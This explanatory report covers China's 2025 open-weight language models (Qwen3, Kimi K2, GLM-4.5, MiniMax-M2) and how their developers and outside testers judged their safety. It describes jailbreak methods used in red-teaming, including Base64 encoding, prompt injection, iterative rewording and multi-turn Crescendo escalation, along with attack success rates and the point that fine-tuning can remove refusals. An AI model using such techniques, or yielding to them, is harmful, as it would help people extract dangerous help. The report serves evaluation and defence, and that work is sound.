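# Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax: China's open-weight AI models of 2025 and how their safety was judged

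## The models released in 2025 and what open weights means

Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and the MiniMax-M series are large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Four Chinese companies released them in 2025. Qwen comes from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, and Kimi from Moonshot AI, a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent. GLM comes from Zhipu, a spin-off of Tsinghua University that now goes by Z.ai, and the MiniMax-M series from the startup MiniMax. All four companies let anyone download and run the models. The best-known Chinese release of the year came from a fifth company, DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off a record one-day loss in market value for the chipmaker Nvidia in January, but Alibaba had been publishing open models well before that.

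Most methods for keeping an AI model from helping people cause harm assume that its developer stays in control of it, but a developer who releases a model openly gives up much of that control.

### What the developer hands over

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on the Chinese developers, calls a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Developers usually keep the training data private, so many people object to calling such models "open source". Withholding the data is also becoming the norm. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that models with available training data fell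 from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. The smallest Qwen3 model can run on a phone. Kimi K2 Thinking is a 594-gigabyte download, but the software developer Awni Hannun ran it on two high-end desktop Macs, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Questions typed into those Macs never reach Moonshot, so the company cannot log them, filter them or close the account of a user who asks for something dangerous. It can do all of these things when people use the model through its own website.

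Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and the developers encourage it. Qwen, the Alibaba Cloud team that makes the Qwen models, recommends several free software packages for fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement offers builders who want full control a "base" version, which hasn't had the final training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Fine-tuning can teach a model medical vocabulary or a company's house style, but it can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because that tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else.

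Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back. If Alibaba deleted every Qwen3 file from its own pages, the copies on other people's disks would keep working, because running them requires no contact with Alibaba. Many of those copies are also public. Longpre and colleagues describe groups that repackage other developers' models to run on cheaper hardware; three of the biggest account for over 22% of recent downloads. If someone finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

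### Total and active parameters

Nearly all the large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or a fragment of one), so their size is given as both total and active parameters. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a design in which almost every layer has 384 small sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, the model selects 8 of them to run, along with one that always runs.

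The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, since any expert may be needed next. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes. Moonshot chose its high ratio of total to active parameters after small-scale experiments in which models improved as it added experts and kept the active part fixed. A model with 48 times as many experts as it uses at once needed 1.69 times less computation to predict text as accurately as one with 8 times as many. Such savings appeal to any company, but especially to one that US export controls cut off from the best chips, and Meinhardt and colleagues give this as the reason for the design's popularity in China.

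Some developers put both numbers in the name. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active.

### The releases in order

| Release (2025) | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | 456 billion | 45.9 billion |
| 29 April | Qwen3 (largest version) | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| June | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | 456 billion | 45.9 billion |
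| 11 July | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 355 billion | 32 billion |
| 27 October | MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | 230 billion | 10 billion |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

The first of these models was MiniMax's, which *MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presented in January. It matters here mainly as the base for MiniMax-M1.

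Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in eight sizes at once, from 0.6 billion parameters to the 235-billion-parameter flagship, to suit users ranging from hobbyists to banks. Users could switch each model between a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a faster direct mode. In July, Alibaba split the two modes of the larger models into separate, improved versions with "2507" in their names.

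MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model for long inputs that accepts up to 1 million tokens, eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1. According to the company's paper, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage (training by trial and reward) took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. The full cost of building M1 was higher, because that sum excludes training the January model it was based on and then training that model on a further 7.5 trillion tokens.

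The emphasis moved to agents with Kimi K2. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Moonshot trained K2 on large numbers of simulated tool-use sessions. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 seventeen days after K2. It wanted one model that was good at reasoning, coding and agent work. The technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes training a specialist model for each domain and then training a single model on the specialists' outputs. Zhipu also released GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, and an update, GLM-4.6, in September.

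MiniMax-M2 was a smaller model. MiniMax pitched it as cheap and fast for coding and agents, and argued that 10 billion active parameters let a developer run more agents on the same budget. Caixin's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) described the release as part of a "fierce price war" among Chinese developers. Ten days later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. According to the company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. MiniMax released an update to M2, called M2.1, on 23 December.

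The licences place few conditions on users. Qwen3 is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits use, modification and redistribution and grants rights to any patents involved. GLM-4.5 uses the MIT licence, which is just as permissive but does not mention patents, and NVIDIA (2025), which hosts MiniMax-M2, lists the same licence for that model. Moonshot uses a modified MIT licence whose only added condition is that a company must credit Kimi if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or takes in more than $20 million a month. Alibaba had been stricter a year earlier, when it limited some of its Qwen2.5 models to research. None of the 2025 licences restricts what people may use the models for.

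### How close they came to the closed models

Very close on one popular measure, and less close on others.

The popular measure is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a system also used in chess. In a snapshot that Meinhardt and colleagues took on 4 December 2025, closed models from Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI scored slightly higher than the best models from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu. The margins were so small that the leaderboard listed all of them, along with Anthropic's top model, as tied for first place. Among open-weight models, the Chinese ones were clearly ahead. GLM-4.6 led with 1442 points, followed by Kimi K2 Thinking with 1438. The best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had 1368 and ranked below 22 releases from five Chinese companies.

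Under the Elo formula, a lead of 74 points means that voters would prefer GLM-4.6 to gpt-oss-120b about 60% of the time. This lead is modest, and it reflects what people like to read. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of ten tests, gpt-oss-120b scores higher, with 59 to GLM-4.6's 56. Kimi K2 Thinking scores highest among the open models in the Stanford table, with 66.

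That table omits MiniMax-M2, but MiniMax published the model's index score next to those of its closed rivals:

| Model | Weights | Intelligence Index | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | Closed | 69 | 26.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 63 | 17.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | Open | 61 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 60 | 21.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | Open | 56 | 13.3 |

GPT-5 correctly answered about twice as many of the very hard, expert-level questions in the last column as either Chinese model. The gap was narrower on practical coding. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 71.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5 and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

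Meinhardt and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any of these numbers, because developers can game leaderboards, many benchmark scores come from the developers themselves, and benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. They add that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, got different scores for many leading models when it ran the tests itself. Moonshot's footnotes show how much the set-up matters. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search the web, ahead of GPT-5's 41.7%. Moonshot had blocked access to Hugging Face during the test because answers might have leaked there, and without the block the score was 51.3%. Moonshot also measured the GPT-5 score itself, on the text-only questions, while OpenAI had published 35.2% for the full set.

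By the end of 2025, the best Chinese open models seem to have been a little behind the best closed ones on most work and clearly behind on the hardest questions, though they were good enough for many users.

### Who downloaded them

In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old, and US developers for 15.8%. This was the first time that China had come out ahead. Longpre and colleagues, who report these figures, excluded older models because automated software keeps downloading some very old ones that hardly anyone uses. Since 2020, the US share is 27.5% and the Chinese share 6.3%.

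Neither China nor the United States accounts for a majority of recent downloads. Individual users with no affiliation were credited with 33.8%, and international or online groups with another 23.8%. Many of these groups repackage companies' models, and the ranking credits the copies to them, so the national shares probably understate how much people rely on both Chinese and American models. Counting adapted models by the model they were built on avoids this problem. According to the Stanford brief, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on a Chinese model. In the same month, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models.

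Most of the 17.1% came from DeepSeek, which had 9.6% and is not one of the companies covered here. Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%, which leaves about three points for all other Chinese developers. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had been out for only a few weeks when the count ended, and MiniMax-M2 had not yet come out.

Downloads are a weak measure of how much people use a model, "at best proxies" in the words of Longpre and colleagues. One cloud company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a thousand hobbyists may each download it and use it only briefly. Download counts leave out people who reach a model through its developer's app or website, and they don't show which country a model ends up in or what anyone does with it. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, fewer than the smallest Qwen3, so we can infer little from the totals about how many people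 run a model the size of Kimi K2, which matters most for the more serious risks.

The companies kept releasing new models in 2026. In January, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which works with images as well as text. Kimi K3 is the next generation. By November, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on an unrelated family of models, was using Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 as the open-weight models to beat.

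## What the developers published about safety

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu released the weights of their 2025 models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, one and a half to two and a half weeks before publishing technical reports on them. By the time the reports appeared, anyone could download the models, so an outsider who found a gap in the safety testing was too late to delay the release.

None of the three reports contains a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests how much a model could help someone do serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. Moonshot and Zhipu tested whether the model refuses harmful requests or can pick out the safe answer to a question. Such results matter more for a chatbot on the company's own website than for a model with released weights, because users with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. OpenAI ran the more relevant kind of test on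 gpt-oss, its open-weight model. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, OpenAI said it had fine-tuned gpt-oss on biological and hacking tasks to estimate the worst that someone could do with it, and had published the findings.

### Qwen3 and its separate filter

Alibaba published a great deal about Qwen3's performance and almost nothing about its safety. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in December 2025, scores the company's public documents against a long list of items, with one point or none for each. All twelve items on risk (numbers 47 to 58) score zero. They include the risks Alibaba considered, the results of any risk tests, the names of outside testers, the mitigations it used and whether they worked, and the level of risk at which it would hold a model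 back. One of the twelve, on preventing theft of the weights, hardly matters for Qwen3 because Alibaba publishes the weights.

The zeros reflect a lack of disclosure, since a developer can earn several of these points by reporting that it does nothing. A company that says it has no risk thresholds, for example, gets the point for risk thresholds. Alibaba may have tested Qwen3 carefully in private, but it didn't say publicly whether it had. It did get credit for listing the abilities it trained for and publishing benchmark results on them. Alibaba also wrote in its report that it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of text by educational value, subject and safety to help it choose training data, but Stanford CRFM found the account of the methods too vague to earn a point.

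In autumn 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a set of small models built only to judge whether text is harmful, and described them in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). An operator runs the filter alongside a chat model to label the user's prompt or the model's reply as safe, unsafe or controversial and assign it a category of harm. Eight categories apply to both prompts and replies, including violence, self-harm, illegal acts such as hacking, and "politically sensitive topics". A ninth, for prompts only, covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. One version judges a complete reply, while another judges each token as the chat model produces it, so that the operator can stop a reply partway through.

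The "controversial" label exists because operators disagree about what counts as unsafe. To find the borderline cases, the team trained a lenient classifier and a severe one on half of its data, ran both on the other half, and marked as controversial any text the two classified differently. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Operators can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which allows it.

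Alibaba's headline scores slightly overstate the filter's performance. The largest version averages 90.0 on seven English tests of harmful prompts, against 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard. The measure, F1, penalises both missed harms and false alarms. For each test, however, the team counted whichever mode scored higher. An operator has to pick one mode, and with either one the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. The filter's biggest lead is on Alibaba's private test of politically sensitive text in Chinese, where it scored 88.6 on prompts and 90.4 on replies, and no competitor scored above 48.3 on either.

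The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also includes a safety test of a small Qwen3 chat model, Qwen3-4B, from the April family. The team gave it 2,000 harmful prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. One automated judge rated 64.7% of the model's direct-mode answers safe, and a harsher judge rated 47.5% safe. The team then trained the model further, using Qwen3Guard to score its answers. When the training rewarded only safety, the model refused 96.6% of requests. When it also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model refused 5.3%, and the share of safe answers rose to 98.1% by the first judge and 86.5% by the second.

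The small model that Alibaba released in April gave unsafe answers to between a third and just over half of these prompts, and by autumn the company knew how to reduce that share a lot. The two judges differed by 17 points on the same answers, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure of this kind.

People who run the weights can avoid both remedies. Qwen3Guard is a separate program, and Qwen3 works just as well without it. A bank with a customer chatbot will probably want the filter, but someone looking for help with a crime won't install it. The extra safety training changes the weights, but anyone can keep using the original Qwen3-4B.

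### Moonshot's red-teaming of Kimi K2

Moonshot disclosed more. *Kimi K2* briefly describes the model's safety training, then has a section on red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. For the training, people wrote starter prompts on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An "attack" model turned these into jailbreaks, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play or an academic discussion. A target model answered, and a judge model assessed whether the attack had worked.

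The tests followed a similar pattern, with people checking the results. Moonshot used Promptfoo, a tool that writes attack prompts automatically, and chose nearly 50 topics in five groups. It paired every topic with several attack strategies:

- a plain request
- the same request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits
- prompt injection, which adds text meant to override the model's instructions
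- an "iterative jailbreak", in which software keeps rewording the request until something works
- Crescendo, a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates over several turns

The tool generated three prompts for each pairing, or six where it could write in both English and Chinese. Moonshot ran the attacks on Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3. Human reviewers then checked the answers in several rounds, with one person judging all of each test set to keep the standard consistent.

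Kimi K2 passed at least 97% of the tests that used plain requests in four of the groups and 78% in the security group, which covers risks such as malicious code and leaking hidden instructions. It did worse against the two strategies that adapt to its answers. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model withstood.

| Group | Strategy | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
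| Harmful | Iterative jailbreak | 92.16 | 74.51 | 66.67 | 72.55 |
| Harmful | Crescendo | 64.71 | 86.27 | 64.71 | 80.39 |
| Criminal | Iterative jailbreak | 57.57 | 53.03 | 21.21 | 25.76 |
| Criminal | Crescendo | 56.06 | 59.09 | 31.81 | 42.42 |
| Misinformation | Iterative jailbreak | 63.97 | 69.84 | 53.97 | 84.13 |
| Misinformation | Crescendo | 85.71 | 84.13 | 55.56 | 88.89 |
| Privacy | Iterative jailbreak | 76.67 | 96.67 | 100 | 93.33 |
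| Privacy | Crescendo | 96.67 | 100 | 100 | 96.67 |
| Security | Iterative jailbreak | 43.90 | 78.04 | 60.97 | 43.90 |
| Security | Crescendo | 68.29 | 87.80 | 87.80 | 68.29 |

Moonshot reports pass rates to two decimal places, which suggests more precision than the tests could deliver. It doesn't give the number of prompts behind each percentage, but the Criminal group has eleven topics, and six prompts on each would make 66. The group's four Crescendo pass rates all match whole numbers out of 66: 37 passes for Kimi K2, 39 for Qwen3, 28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 for DeepSeek-V3. The total of 66 is an inference and does not apply to every row, since the plain requests in the same group fit a total of 264.

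The standard error of a proportion p measured on n prompts is √(p(1−p)/n). If n is 66, that is about 6 percentage points for p = 0.56, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points either way. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 are two prompts apart, so this row doesn't show which of them resists better. Kimi K2 leads DeepSeek-V3 by 16 prompts, or 24 points, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference and unlikely to be luck. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, since six prompts on one topic are not six independent trials.

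In its commentary, Moonshot highlights the top row of the table, where Kimi K2 did much better than the others. It does not discuss the iterative jailbreaks on security, where Kimi K2 withstood 44% and Qwen3 78%. Those percentages are consistent with 41 prompts, and even with so few, chance is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap. Qwen3 scored higher than Kimi K2 in seven of the ten rows. Moonshot's report therefore contains more about how Alibaba's flagship model withstands attacks than Alibaba's own report.

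Moonshot's safety comparison is also limited because it tested Kimi K2 only against other open models, whereas its capability tables included closed models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Moonshot noted that tests involving the misuse of tools suit agents better and may have little relevance for a basic language model. This caveat is odd, since Moonshot promoted Kimi K2 as an agent. The safety section describes no test in which the model had working tools to misuse.

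The eleven criminal topics include chemical and biological weapons. A model passes if it gives away nothing harmful and fails if it gives an answer it shouldn't have. The table doesn't show whether a failing answer was correct, or whether it would have helped anyone who already had a search engine, so this is not a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### GLM-4.5 and the multiple-choice test

Safety was one of the criteria Zhipu's annotators used to compare answers during training. Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese on seven subjects, including illegal activities, mental health and privacy. The model scored 89.87%, about the same as Kimi K2 (90.5%) and GPT-4.1 (89.7%). Its lowest score was 77.4%, on unfairness and bias, where Zhipu acknowledged that it had work to do.

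SafetyBench mostly measures whether a model can identify what people consider safe. A question might describe someone who has taken too many painkillers and list four responses, from which the model picks the best. This takes knowledge and some judgement, which capable models tend to have anyway. The model doesn't have to write anything, and the test doesn't press it to say something harmful. Zhipu nonetheless presented GLM-4.5's 91% on illegal activities as a sign that the model does well at preventing harmful responses.

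Two other models scored similarly on the SafetyBench questions about illegal activities, Kimi K2 at 93.3% and DeepSeek-V3 at 90.7%. But Kimi K2 withstood 56% of Moonshot's multi-turn attacks on criminal topics, while DeepSeek-V3 withstood 32%. These results suggest that a model can identify the safe answer in a test and still give an unsafe one when a user leads it there step by step. Zhipu published no adversarial test of GLM-4.5 that would show how well it resists such attacks.

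### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, had eight outside experts grade eight companies on safety in November 2025 and published the results in December. The experts used 35 indicators in six areas and evidence gathered up to 8 November. They looked at GLM-4.6 for Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, and at Qwen3-Max for Alibaba, a later model than the Qwen3 family released in April. The institute did not grade Moonshot or MiniMax, so the description of safety training in MiniMax's January paper didn't get this kind of outside review.

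| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Meta | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D | B |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | F | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | D+ | D+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | D | B- |
| Information sharing | C- | D+ | D- | C | A- |
| Overall | D | D- | D | D | C+ |

Anthropic had the best grade of the eight companies. Z.ai scored 1.12 and Alibaba 0.98 on a scale where an A is worth 4, so the difference between D and D- means very little. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, scored 1.10 and 1.17. On these grades, weak disclosure isn't limited to Chinese companies. The larger gap is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which publish detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other five. Even those three had not run controlled trials of whether their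 models help people cause harm, and independent experts had not checked their safety evaluations.

Alibaba, like Meta and DeepSeek, did not return the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai did, and its answers are the fullest account of its safety work in the index. It reported that 20 to 30 technical staff worked on safety and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state body under the industry ministry, had evaluated its models for "general safety issues". Z.ai gives outside testers a version without safety training, sets no limit on the number of queries, and lets them publish after release without asking permission. The reviewers specifically praised that freedom to publish.

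Other answers are harder to take at face value. Z.ai chose one of the form's ready-made answers, that all outside evaluations of cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as being under test) took place before most of its staff could use the model. Choosing that answer doesn't establish that anyone ran such evaluations, and the institute found no published results from any. Z.ai also reported having a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, but outsiders can't know what that threshold is. It said it was still working on a plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control.

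The clearest mismatch concerns Z.ai's safety framework, the document in which a company sets out which risks would make it stop or add protections. Z.ai answered that it had published one and was putting it into practice, but the reviewers concluded that it had not published one. Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, a voluntary pledge to develop such a framework for severe risks. Eighteen months later, outsiders still had no framework they could check the company against.

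### What Chinese rules require

The reviewers gave the Chinese companies credit for measures their government requires. A binding national standard from 2025 requires providers to add a visible label to AI-generated content that could mislead people, and to put metadata in every file that identifies it as AI-generated and names the provider. The law also requires Chinese companies to report incidents. The reviewers thought rules like these hold Chinese firms to a firmer minimum standard on some indicators than their Western competitors.

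Such duties work best when a company runs the model as a service. Moonshot can't label what people make with Kimi K2 on their own computers, and it may never hear of an incident there.

Chinese regulation may also partly explain why the developers published so little about safety. Companies register their models with the internet regulator, Alibaba in Zhejiang province and Zhipu in Beijing, and follow the government's voluntary standards partly to pass its assessments. A firm that shows its safety work to an official has less reason to post it online, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that this is part of why Chinese companies make so few public commitments of the American kind. This helps explain limited disclosure in general, but it does less to explain the missing dangerous-capability evaluations, because in late 2025 China had no binding national rule requiring them. A national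 policy framework recommended regular testing for loss of control but had no legal force. A more detailed draft standard in Shanghai listed malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as high-risk abilities, but of these dangers it would require companies to test only for help with cyberattacks.

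## What outside testers found

The companies published little about how people could misuse their models, so most of the evidence comes from security firms, nonprofits and two government institutes. In their tests, it was usually easier to get harmful answers from the Chinese models of 2025 than from the best-protected American ones, though several Western models produced such answers just as easily. The Chinese models were worse at hacking than the leading American ones.

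### Jailbreak tests by security firms

Six days after Kimi K2 came out, SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) reported a security score of 1.55% for the model without a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions), compared with 34.63% for Anthropic's Claude 4. SplxAI, which sells a tool that rewrites system prompts, reported that the tool raised Kimi K2's score to 59.52%.

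The networking company Cisco also sells protection, but its test was more informative. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 standalone messages, then used software to hold whole conversations with it, including Crescendo attacks like those Moonshot had used. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked.

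| Model | Developer's country | Single messages that succeeded (%) | Conversations that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | US | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | China | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Phi-4 | US | 6.35 | 54.20 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| Gemma 3-1B | US | 15.33 | 25.86 |

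All eight models did worse in conversation than on single messages, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model in the same family as Alibaba's flagship, had the widest gap. GLM-4.5-Air did much better. On single messages, it scored within one point of Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b, a difference that could be chance on 1,024 prompts. The two weakest models in conversation came from France and the United States, so the developer's country predicts little in these tests.

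Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the developers' priorities. They note that Google stresses safety in its documents, while Alibaba doesn't discuss it in its technical report. With only eight models, this explanation is a guess. Gemma 3, the most resistant, has only 1 billion parameters, and a model that small may seem resistant because it is bad at following long conversations.

In Moonshot's red-teaming, the largest Qwen3 model withstood most Crescendo conversations, whereas Cisco's attacks succeeded against Qwen3-32B 89% of the time. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different attack software, topics and judges. Rankings within a single test are therefore more informative than scores compared across tests.

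Closed models have the same weakness. Cisco repeated the exercise in 2026 on 15 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that attack conversations succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. The worst was about as weak as Qwen3-32B, and the best was far stronger than any open model in the earlier study. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in how much work experts needed to jailbreak them, a difference that an automated success rate doesn't capture.

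Chinese models also differ a lot from each other. Holistic AI, another vendor, tested each model with about 300 prompts for *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI*. MiniMax-M2 resisted every jailbreak, as Claude did, while the September version of Kimi K2 resisted 42%. But a perfect score on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that a model can withstand a persistent attacker. *OpenRT* (2026) includes attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and it reports success rates of 87% to 97% for one of them on models including MiniMax-M2.

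### Plain requests and Concordia AI's risk index

Alibaba's Qwen3 did well when testers did not disguise harmful requests. AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark, gives models higher scores for declining to help with things that laws or AI companies' policies forbid. In the November 2025 results collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), the July version of the largest Qwen3 scored 0.79 out of 1, below GPT-5 (0.93) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.90) but above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.74). GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.55, ahead of xAI's Grok-4 (0.40). GLM-4.5-Air's weakest area was system and operational risks, which include attacks on computers, where it scored 0.29.

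Coverage was patchy: the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) has no score for GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max on Stanford's other main safety benchmark.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first monitoring report from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, for the third quarter of 2025. Concordia follows models from 15 developers and scores them on capability and safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Capability is relevant because a refusal matters more when the model could have helped. A capable model with weak safeguards gets a high risk index.

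Qwen's and MiniMax's indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early in the year under review and then fell. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. On a test of 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

Concordia's biology results come closest to filling the gap the developers left. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth. These figures cover all the models tested, so the weakness is industry-wide. In a separate test of biological ability, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

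### CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published its *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* on 12 December. CAISI judged the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved. CVE-Bench tests hacking on known flaws in real software, and Cybench tests it on exercises from hacking competitions.

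| Test | Subject | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
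| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Kimi K2 Thinking did better on exam questions than on long practical tasks. It beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests and came close to it on general knowledge. On Cybench it solved 40.0%, no better than DeepSeek V3.1 and worse than the open-weight gpt-oss, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It compared better on CVE-Bench, where it scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 and 8 higher than gpt-oss. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek, which understates the CVE-Bench result.

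CAISI's 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified is well below the 71.3% that Moonshot had reported. Moonshot probably didn't inflate its figure, because CAISI's score for GPT-5 is also lower than Moonshot's, by 12 points. CAISI wrote in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that its results on this benchmark tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of different prompts, tools and computing budgets. But the gap between Moonshot's model and GPT-5 did widen, from under 4 points in Moonshot's figures to nearly 7 in CAISI's.

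CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China and would like to see American models ahead, which is a reason to read its findings with care. But its capability results don't depend much on trust, because most of the benchmarks are public and Moonshot could rerun them. Moonshot itself also reports lower coding scores for its model than for GPT-5.

CAISI measured how well Kimi K2 Thinking could hack, but its published summary reports no tests of misuse safeguards, such as whether the model would refuse to hack or how easily a jailbreak would change its answer. It also reports no tests of help with biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also found that adoption was low. A month after release, the model had been downloaded from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

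### Chinese Communist Party talking points

CAISI also measured how closely Kimi K2 Thinking follows the Chinese government's line. It asked the model a set of questions and checked each answer against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score is the average percentage of those points that the answers agree with. For example, an answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%.

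Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% for censorship in Chinese, level with DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English, and censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. Testing the model only in English would therefore miss most of the censorship.

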